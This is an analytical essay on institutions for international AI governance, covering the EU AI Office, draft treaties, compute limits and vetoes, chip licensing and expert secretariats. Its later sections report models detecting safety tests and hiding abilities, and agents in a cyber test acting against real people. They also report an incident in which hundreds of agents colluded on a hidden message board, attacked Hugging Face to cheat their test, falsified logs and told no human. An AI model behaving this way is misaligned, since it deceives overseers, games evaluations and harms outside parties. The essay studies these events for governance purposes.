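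Staffing is a more immediate limit. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for every provider that received a request in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026) cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 people in the AI safety unit in the autumn. However broad their legal powers, these officials can examine only a few models closely at a time.

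The EU changed the Office's position in July 2026 with a law known as the digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It provides for the Office to have "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget. It also makes the Office the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise have supervised many of these systems.

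For such systems, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is needed. The Office can also make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties. Articles 91 to 93 contain no similar right to enter premises to investigate the underlying model, so the Office would have to request access to it.

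### Is the AI Office too close to politics?

The officials who evaluate models work for the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes Europe's AI industry. Commissioners could delay a well-founded case because they fear tariffs or want to attract investment. There is some evidence of such pressure. According to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues were weighing the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of stricter regulation. In September 2025 the Commission held back a competition fine against Google, reportedly because the trade commissioner worried about the American reaction.

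The Commission imposed that €2.95 billion fine a few days later, which supports defenders of the arrangement. They can also point out that the Commission has enforced competition law against powerful companies for decades, and that commissioners may not take instructions from governments. And they can argue that removing a widely used model from the market affects millions of people, so someone who answers to an elected parliament should take responsibility for it. A separate agency would also face a legal obstacle, because since 1958 the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions may hand to other bodies.

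Court review only partly addresses the criticism, because judges can strike down a fine the Commission imposed for political reasons but can rarely force it to pursue a company it would rather leave alone. The qualified alert is the Act's best protection against such inaction, but it is weak because the Commission can ignore it. The Commission also decides whether to renew the terms of the experts who issue these alerts, which gives them a reason not to embarrass it.

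The omnibus contains a better model for this. If a national authority suspects that an AI system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't. Article 90 sets no such deadline for answering the panel's alerts. Adding one would leave the decision with the Commission but make warnings harder to ignore. An international agency could give its own scientific panel the same right to a reasoned answer, and publish both the alert and the reply with trade secrets removed.

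### From companies to states

An international agency could fairly easily copy the presumption, the expert alert and the procedure for changing the threshold, but it would have much more trouble copying the Commission's power to declare a breach.

In EU cases the accused is a company, so no government votes on its own conduct. The Commission has been less firm when judging governments. In 2016, for example, it recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. An AI agency's most important cases might be about whether Norland's government had hidden a training run or protected a company that did. Norland would have allies in the council, would fund part of the agency's budget and could leave the treaty. A company can leave the EU market, but it then loses its sales there.

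The Commission also depends on institutions that no AI agency would have at the start. National authorities enforce its fines, police can help its inspectors, and all 27 member states accept the Court's rulings as binding. Governments can tolerate a regulator that decides without them partly because judges can correct it. Without a court, staff with the Commission's powers would have the final word on the facts and the law. States that want to give an agency's staff similar authority would therefore need to create an independent review body at the same time, with a way to fill its seats if governments cannot agree.

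The AI Act lets the Commission recall a model without a vote by European governments, but the American government could still retaliate. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Washington opposes international regulation of AI, so recalling one of their models could lead to a trade dispute with the United States.

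## What proposals for an AI agency give to staff and to states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty for an AI agency. It accommodates American power by giving the United States a veto. China would also have a veto, and the two countries would lead a coalition of states. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, could lead to human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

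The coalition's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. A director-general would lead its secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body. The Council would appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Because the Council would act by consensus, neither government could dismiss a director-general alone, but either could block a second term. Other member states would have no vote, but they could join the Council's discussions if invited, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

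### Which decisions the staff would make

The draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the frontier in mid-2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could easily reach the limit on undeclared hardware.

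For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run beforehand and give the technical body's staff access to all the training code and data. The staff can refuse the run if they don't get enough access, but they cannot authorize it alone. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must also approve it in writing, and either can demand changes. A university in Norland would therefore need permission from officials of two foreign governments to train a model of this size.

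The staff have more control over the rules that the inspectors apply. They keep a list of permitted training techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only those. A new technique is illegal at that scale until the staff add it to the list. They can also exempt activities that the director-general considers safe, such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. If the staff cannot verify how a data centre is using its chips, the owner must switch the chips off.

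If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the staff can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until they judge it safe to continue. In a large data centre, a pause may come too late. Norland's 50,000 chips, at 40 percent utilization, would complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in about 83 minutes, so most of the protection has to come from approval before the run starts.

If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last 30 days and then need the Council's approval.

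### What happens when one government objects

Each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body, and the Council can act only by consensus. The table shows the results, assuming that consensus requires both governments' approval.

| Decision | One member objects | One member does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Staff make a routine change to a limit | Change fails | Change stands |
| Staff make an urgent change | Lapses after 30 days at the latest | Lapses after 30 days |
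| A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is due to start | Does not start | Does not start |
| Staff pause a run under way | Run continues | Run stays paused |
| A state requests a challenge inspection | No inspection | No inspection |
| A state asks for a finding of violation | No finding | No finding |

A routine change therefore stands by default, but one vote can overturn it, whereas negative consensus would require both votes. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto, so a company could work for months on a technique the staff had permitted and then lose that permission.

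Urgent changes are less secure than routine ones. If the US government were too divided to take a position, a routine reduction in the limit would remain in force, but an urgent one would lapse. A director-general who expected a slow answer might therefore use the routine procedure even in an emergency. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could repeat an urgent change every 30 days, which would make the Council's approval matter little.

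The rules for training runs have a similar quirk. China could stop an American run before it began by having its inspector withhold approval, but once the run was under way, the United States could veto a pause. The draft has no provision for withdrawing approval, although new evidence about a model is most likely to appear during training.

Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consensus because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax the limits. But it also lets one government stop the staff from tightening them, even though a fixed limit gets looser in practice as algorithms improve. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better training methods, which would slow the loosening if the ban worked.

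Adding members to the Council would make staff decisions even less secure, because each new member gets a veto. If members decide independently and each lets 95 percent of staff decisions stand, about 90 percent will stand under a Council of two, but only about 70 percent under a Council of seven.

### When the suspect has a veto

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a secret training run at a Chinese military site. The United States can ask China to explain, and China must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unconvincing, the United States can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, which China can refuse. The procedure would be the same if China suspected the United States.

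Scher and colleagues modelled this inspection on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's Council votes to stop it. Their version needs the consent of both members of their proposed Council, even if one is the accused. The inspected state must also approve the members of the team.

The Council also decides whether a state has violated the agreement and what should follow, such as extra monitoring, the surrender of chips or a call for sanctions. No article bars an accused state from taking part in these decisions, so the staff could have convincing evidence against China and the Council could still fail to reach a verdict.

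A case against Norland could move much faster. If the two governments agreed, they could order an inspection, and Norland would have to grant access within 24 hours. They could then find a violation and call for sanctions, and Norland would have no vote. The agency would therefore have more power over countries with little frontier AI than over the two that have most of it.

The draft also deals with deadlock by letting a state act alone, under Article XII, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The state may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the hardware. Except in emergencies, it must try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a state with a seat could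 block a finding that its own attack was disproportionate.

When the Council deadlocks over one of its own members, the accuser's judgment therefore counts for more than the staff's. Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. They also hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling. That may work in Norland's case, but the United States would have little reason to wait for a ruling that China could block. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centre could also start a war, so China might doubt that the United States would attack.

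In a Council of two, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide alone. The drafters could instead allow any challenge inspection the staff recommend unless both governments reject it. This would give the staff the deciding say on access, while a verdict and any penalty would still need both governments to agree. Neither military would like admitting inspectors on an international official's recommendation, but each would gain the same access to the other's sites.

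### Why a government might trust only its own inspectors

Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced. Scher and colleagues reasonably expect both to insist on this.

One reason is that a government might lose a war if it misses a secret project, while the agency's staff would lose their reputation. The government will therefore want to investigate faint suspicions that a careful inspectorate would drop. Governments also have satellites, intercepted messages and informants, and may not want to reveal an informant to an office that employs other countries' citizens. Scher and colleagues think that giving the agency its own intelligence service would be unprecedented and unnecessary, since members already have strong reasons to watch each other.

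The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for doing without a secretariat by verifying their missile treaties themselves. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty. But when the United States left another of these treaties in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, no neutral inspectorate could rule on the accusation. A government's own evidence may convince its president, but it is less likely to convince the allies it needs for sanctions.

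National intelligence is also better at finding data centres than at learning what their chips are doing. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and one with 10,000 can probably be found, but it is unclear whether one with 1,000 can be, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Inspectors need access to the site to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Ho and colleagues therefore expected high-stakes AI agreements to depend on negotiated verification rather than on each state's own surveillance. They warned that such negotiations often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

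As with the OPCW's two laboratories, requiring the agency's staff and American intelligence to agree before anyone acts would prevent most false accusations but miss more violations. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of detecting a secret project, they would catch 49 percent of projects when both had to agree and 91 percent when either was enough, though a mistake by either could then produce a false accusation.

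Article XII lets one government act on its own evidence, so a false accusation could end in an air strike. The staff would also rely on governments for tips, and governments would use the staff's data, so neither would be fully independent of the other. If the agency had to publish its own assessment before any attack, except in an emergency, other members could at least see whether it agreed with the attacking government.

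### Certifying national regulators

An agency could also judge governments' regulations instead of individual training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor national rules. National regulators would deal with the companies, for example by reviewing risk assessments before large training runs. Under a separate agreement, a country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

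Ho and colleagues describe similar arrangements in aviation and finance, where some international bodies check whether countries have adopted the right rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. States also refuse entry to flights from countries that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. An AI agency needs fewer inspectors and less access to trade secrets to check countries' rules than to examine every training run. This approach also leaves the most sensitive decisions about companies to their own governments, which should make it easier for states to join.

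The threat to withhold chips is credible because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the threat is weaker against a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, and a chip exporter might be reluctant to withhold chips from an ally.

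A certificate also combines the finding with the penalty. If a refusal automatically stops chip imports, governments will lobby over the certificate as they lobbied over the IAEA's use of "non-compliance". A certificate is also weak evidence about a single case, because Norland could have excellent laws and a competent regulator that still overlooked one company's run. Belfield's agency would eventually try data centre audits and inspections, which would help find such runs.

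### Chips that stop without permission

Some proposals would build the default into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes one option, a licence that lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations. After that, the chip slows sharply or stops until its owner gets a new licence. If the authority does nothing, training therefore slows sharply or stops, whereas under most treaties it would continue.

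Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that either a national regulator or a treaty body could issue the licences. Norland's own regulator might keep renewing licences for a company that Norland wanted to protect. A treaty body could refuse, but it could also stop harmless work worldwide because of a backlog, a budget cut or a dispute over who should be director-general. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewals could be automatic in normal conditions, which avoids that danger but means someone must actively refuse a renewal. They warn that well-funded states might tamper with licences enforced only by a chip's built-in software.

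One proposal would have an expert panel revise the compute limits regularly. The panel could use broad tests of ability to set each new limit, lowering it when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. The tests would not trigger a pause directly, because they may miss dangers nobody has thought of. The panel would give staff or regulators a documented reason for each change, which would make the change harder to dismiss as political.

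In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) also relies on chips that report how people use them, but worries more about abuse of the controls. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative drives users to unsupervised ones and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers. Gomes therefore proposes that regional authorities, for example under the African Union, do some of the verification so that rich countries don't control all of it.

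In this scheme, chips must report their compliance at regular intervals, and those that miss a report face limits on what they can do. Gomes also wants several governments to authorize any remote slowdown or loss of a licence, so that no state can switch off a rival's computers. These rules conflict if the limits include a slowdown. If the limits apply automatically, a technical fault could restrict a hospital's chips without anyone deciding to. But requiring governments to agree first could let Norland's allies protect a company that had stopped reporting. One solution would be to apply a mild limit automatically and require governments' approval for anything more severe.

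### Who would declare the breach?

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and "necessary implementation and oversight authority". The World Internet Conference is an organization based in Beijing, and experts from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed to the report. The experts want the UN to have a central role because almost every country belongs to it and because they object to small groups of countries making the rules. An appendix lists emergency measures that countries might coordinate, such as suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model.

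The UN's scientific panel would help classify risks. Experts would discuss routine risks, while the most serious would go to senior officials and, if necessary, heads of government. The WHO does roughly the opposite, since its director-general alone declares the gravest outbreaks. Heads of government can commit money and armies, which no official can, but they can also deadlock. The experts who classified a risk would have considerable power, because their classification would determine who dealt with it.

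The table compares the US–China draft with Gomes's scheme and with the Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023.

| Step | US–China draft | Gomes's scheme | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Treaty sets limits; staff can change them unless a member vetoes | States negotiate standards | Organization sets standards, perhaps with expert bodies |
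| Opening an inquiry | Both Council members must agree to a challenge inspection | Fixed list of triggers; silent on who applies them | Silent |
| Establishing facts | Staff, and the US and China separately | Chip records, scheduled reviews and audits | Anything from self-reporting to inspections |
| Declaring a breach | Council, by consensus | Silent | Silent |
| Choosing a response | Council, or one state acting alone | Escalating penalties, then referral to an enforcement body | States might restrict imports |
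| Reviewing the result | Council reviews attacks and other protective actions | Independent review bodies | Silent |

Ho and colleagues were comparing possible institutions rather than drafting a treaty, and they said it was unclear which processes would be both legitimate and effective. Gomes does not say who would decide whether a breach has occurred, which is more of a problem because the proposal already specifies the penalties. A first breach would lead to mandatory corrections and closer monitoring, a continuing one to suspension of the country's or company's certification, and a serious or repeated one to referral to a "multilateral enforcement body". Gomes compares the referral to the IAEA Board's reports to the Security Council, but the Board can first make a finding of non-compliance, and Gomes does not assign that role to anyone.

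Someone must also apply the triggers for closer scrutiny. A chip's records can show that it exceeded a compute limit, but someone must still judge whether a pattern of use is "anomalous" or a third party's tip is credible. If the treaty named nobody to do this, the certification staff would probably decide. If they suspended Norland's certificate, they would in effect be ruling against Norland, although no government had agreed to give them that power.

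## Do AI's complexity and pace justify stronger secretariat authority?

Supporters of a strong secretariat would not leave its powers to gaps in a treaty. They would assign decisions to staff deliberately, on the ground that AI is too complicated and changes too fast for diplomats. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Councils act more slowly than the technology changes.
2. Findings about AI require expertise that delegates lack.
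3. A secretariat can hire and keep people with that expertise.
4. Staff can establish facts without making political judgments.

### How far AI moves while a council decides

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model should have about a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The estimate depends on the period chosen, and was about 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 89 days for the period since 2024.

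If the horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) during a delay of t days. The table applies this formula to some past procedures.

| Procedure | Length | Growth if doubling takes 131 days | Growth if doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance after the staff's report, 2025 | 12 days | 1.07-fold | 1.10-fold |
| Longest period for objecting to a new EU compute threshold | 6 months | 2.6-fold | 4.1-fold |
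| IAEA Board reports Iran to the Security Council after that finding, 2026 | Almost 15 months | 11-fold | 33-fold |
| IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance after the report of concealment, 2005 | 22 months | 37-fold | About 200-fold |

The same Board produced both the fastest and the slowest result. In 2025 most voting members were ready to act, while in 2003 several wanted to leave room for negotiations. Councils are slow when their members disagree or want to bargain. States can speed them up with deadlines and defaults without letting staff make the final decision.

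Giving the secretariat more authority saves only the time spent waiting for a vote, not the time spent gathering evidence. In the first Iran case, 974 days passed between the first written report and the vote to involve the Security Council. Inspectors were still gathering the main evidence for about the first 157 days, until the November 2003 report. If AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) doubled every 131 days, it would grow about 170-fold over the full 974 days. If the Board had acted on the day it received the November report, the growth would have been only 2.3-fold. But more power over the verdict would not have shortened the OPCW's investigation of Kafr Zeita, where fact-finding itself took years.

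None of these figures measures danger. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons across all valuable work probably vary by several orders of magnitude. The figures also don't account for a model's safeguards or who can use it. A time horizon 37 times longer doesn't mean 37 times the ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

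For the longest delays, the calculation also goes beyond the range that anyone has measured well. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and 37 times that is about 200 hours, or five working weeks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

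The harm from a delay depends on the decision. The Norland company's model does not improve while a council argues about it. After 22 months it would be far behind the best models, and a verdict would come too late to prevent most of the harm the model could do. If a council took as long to update a compute limit, companies would train every new model in the meantime under an outdated rule. AI's pace is therefore a better argument for letting staff adjust limits than for letting them declare breaches.

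### Can anyone check the experts?

Only a few governments have anyone who can judge whether a safety test was any good. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has three years' experience of testing frontier models, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It offers that expertise to companies and says it does not seek to impose requirements on them. A secretariat would be more useful to the many members with no such institute than to Britain, but those members would also be the least able to notice the secretariat's mistakes.

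Even experts struggle with these tests. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. If Norland's treaty had banned models with a horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been legal under the old set and illegal under the new one. The margin of error on the new estimate still ranged from about two hours to eight. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take.

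*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the same data, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The pace of progress is therefore much better established than the level any one model has reached, but a treaty limit on ability would depend on the level.

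A model may also behave differently during a test. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognize tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

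Nuclear inspectors have an easier task here. They wipe surfaces in a plant with cloth and send the samples to laboratories, and laboratories in different countries can check each other's results. Uranium has the same isotopes whether or not anyone is measuring them. Measurements can still leave questions open. At Inshas in Egypt, the IAEA's staff knew what the particles were but not where they had come from, though the governments arguing over the case did not have to take the staff's word for the enrichment level.

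With AI, a second laboratory may add much less. Suppose one laboratory misses a dangerous ability in 20 percent of the models that have it. If a second laboratory's errors are independent, both miss it in only 4 percent. But suppose 15 of those 20 percentage points come from models that detect any test and suppress the ability during it. Both laboratories then miss it in slightly over 15 percent of cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the ability is absent than it would be if their errors were independent.

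Supporters of staff authority can reply that these difficulties are why experts should decide. A delegate who reads "214 minutes" may not ask about the margin of error or suspect that the model noticed the test. This is a good reason to stop delegates from rewriting a technical finding, but a weaker reason for them to trust one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes the overseer can independently evaluate what they oversee. COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use in sentencing, was opaque only because its maker kept the method secret, so disclosure could have solved the problem. Rost thinks disclosing a frontier model's weights and training logs would not be enough if the model can recognize tests.

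Rost compared only six systems of AI governance, was the only rater, and acknowledges that some systems may look weak because they are badly designed rather than because AI is hard to evaluate. Even so, that difficulty affects the staff as much as the council. The delegation model favoured staff partly because it assumed they knew the right answer exactly. If they are often wrong, delegating to them is less useful, and the council will find it harder to tell honest errors from bias.

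The problem is also much worse for some findings than for others. Another team can recount Norland's chips or recalculate its power use. It is harder to verify whether the company's model would help someone make a pathogen. A treaty could leave little scope for challenging repeatable findings. For the rest, it could require staff to give a range and invite a second opinion.

### Can a secretariat hire and keep the experts?

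UN agencies base professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American one. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some people would accept the lower pay for interesting work or out of concern about the risks, but relying on them would skew the staff towards one outlook.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so many of the best candidates for the secretariat's staff will have worked for a company the agency inspects. If staff came in equal numbers from four companies and could not judge a former employer, a quarter of them would be unavailable in each case. Future jobs create a similar conflict. The OPCW limits most of its professional staff to about seven years. The same rule would keep an AI agency's expertise current, but inspectors would spend their last year looking for work, quite possibly at a company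 they had just inspected.

Testing dangerous models also creates risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, about two months after it reported the incident. An international agency that had to stop testing for that long could not issue findings that depended on those tests. It would also need someone outside the secretariat to investigate what its staff had done wrong.

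Good staff still need access to the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore cannot check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

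A treaty could give inspectors the right to see such evidence, but they would still have to keep some of it from the council, where rival governments sit. Hatz describes a study that reached a similar conclusion about American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. More complex safety technologies required more trust between the partners because sharing them risked exposing sensitive information.

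### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example of what outside experts can find. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other shared an unauthorized message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test worked so that they could cheat on it. They realized that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found no agent that alerted a human.

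The work was quick and required no council vote. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on 29 July, and METR published its report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

Most of the improvement during those four weeks came from better access. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and had about 285 by the end of their first visit. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI later calculated that those transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the investigators received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen, which raised coverage to over 90 percent. They discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of the record. At least 96 transcripts contained such changes, although all the changes they found were small tests. If a rule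 had required a final report within a week, the investigators would have based it on less than a third of the evidence.

OpenAI controlled METR's access throughout. It chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information, although METR could state whether important redactions remained unexplained. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. METR accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing. An agency with a treaty right to enter would have less reason to worry about this, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

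Under its terms, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. The investigators left it to courts and governments to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, owed anyone compensation or should face new restrictions.

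Facts could therefore be separated from political judgment in this case, up to a point. Counting the agents on a message board didn't require a view on AI policy. But the terms also excluded factual questions, including the ones a court would most need to answer before deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. Whoever sets the scope of an investigation can influence the verdict without changing the findings. The staff of an AI agency should therefore set the scope, within a mandate that states have agreed beforehand, without having to negotiate it with the company.

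American air accident investigators already have something close to this. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over evidence and decides the probable cause of a crash. US law bars its conclusions from civil lawsuits for damages, so a court must decide separately who should pay. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and would ideally have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. A voluntary system of that kind would still depend on what each company agreed to share.

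### Do AI tools help small delegations?

The three investigators could cover so much material only because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. With similar tools, two diplomats from a small country could question in detail a technical finding that they would once have had to accept or ignore. This weakens the premise that delegates lack the necessary expertise, provided the agency gives them the underlying data.

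But the tools were unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Someone with little training would have caught fewer of these problems than the investigators did. The work also took a lot of computing capacity, and OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute.

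AI tools therefore narrow the gap in reading evidence more than the gap in judging it. If the secretariat and the delegations all use the same company's model, they may make the same mistakes, and that company may itself be under investigation. An AI agency could reduce these risks by analysing the evidence with models from at least two developers and giving small delegations free access to them.

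### Findings, inquiries and responses

AI's complexity is a reason to give staff authority over findings, especially those that another team can reproduce. It is a weak reason to let staff open inquiries, because it takes no special expertise to see that an engineer's tip about an unreported training run is worth asking about.

The better reason for letting staff open inquiries is that evidence can disappear. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had gained enough control over OpenAI's systems that they could have altered the messages fairly easily. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but could not rule it out. Staff who had to wait for the next council meeting would run this risk in every case. A mistaken inquiry is also easier to correct than a wrong verdict, provided that staff protect the company's secrets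 and can close the case quickly.

Neither AI's complexity nor its pace justifies letting the secretariat choose a response. An expert on training logs has no special knowledge of how much economic damage a country should accept to halt a risky project. Pace does support temporary measures, such as the director-general's 30-day powers in the US–China draft. METR's time horizon would grow by about 17 percent in 30 days, so a council that used the whole period to decide would not fall far behind.

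In some emergencies, even the secretariat would be too slow. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours on 11 July, and many had stopped running by the next morning. Only OpenAI or Hugging Face could have intervened in time. For incidents like this, an agency's most useful power would be to check beforehand that a company can detect such behaviour and shut its agents down.
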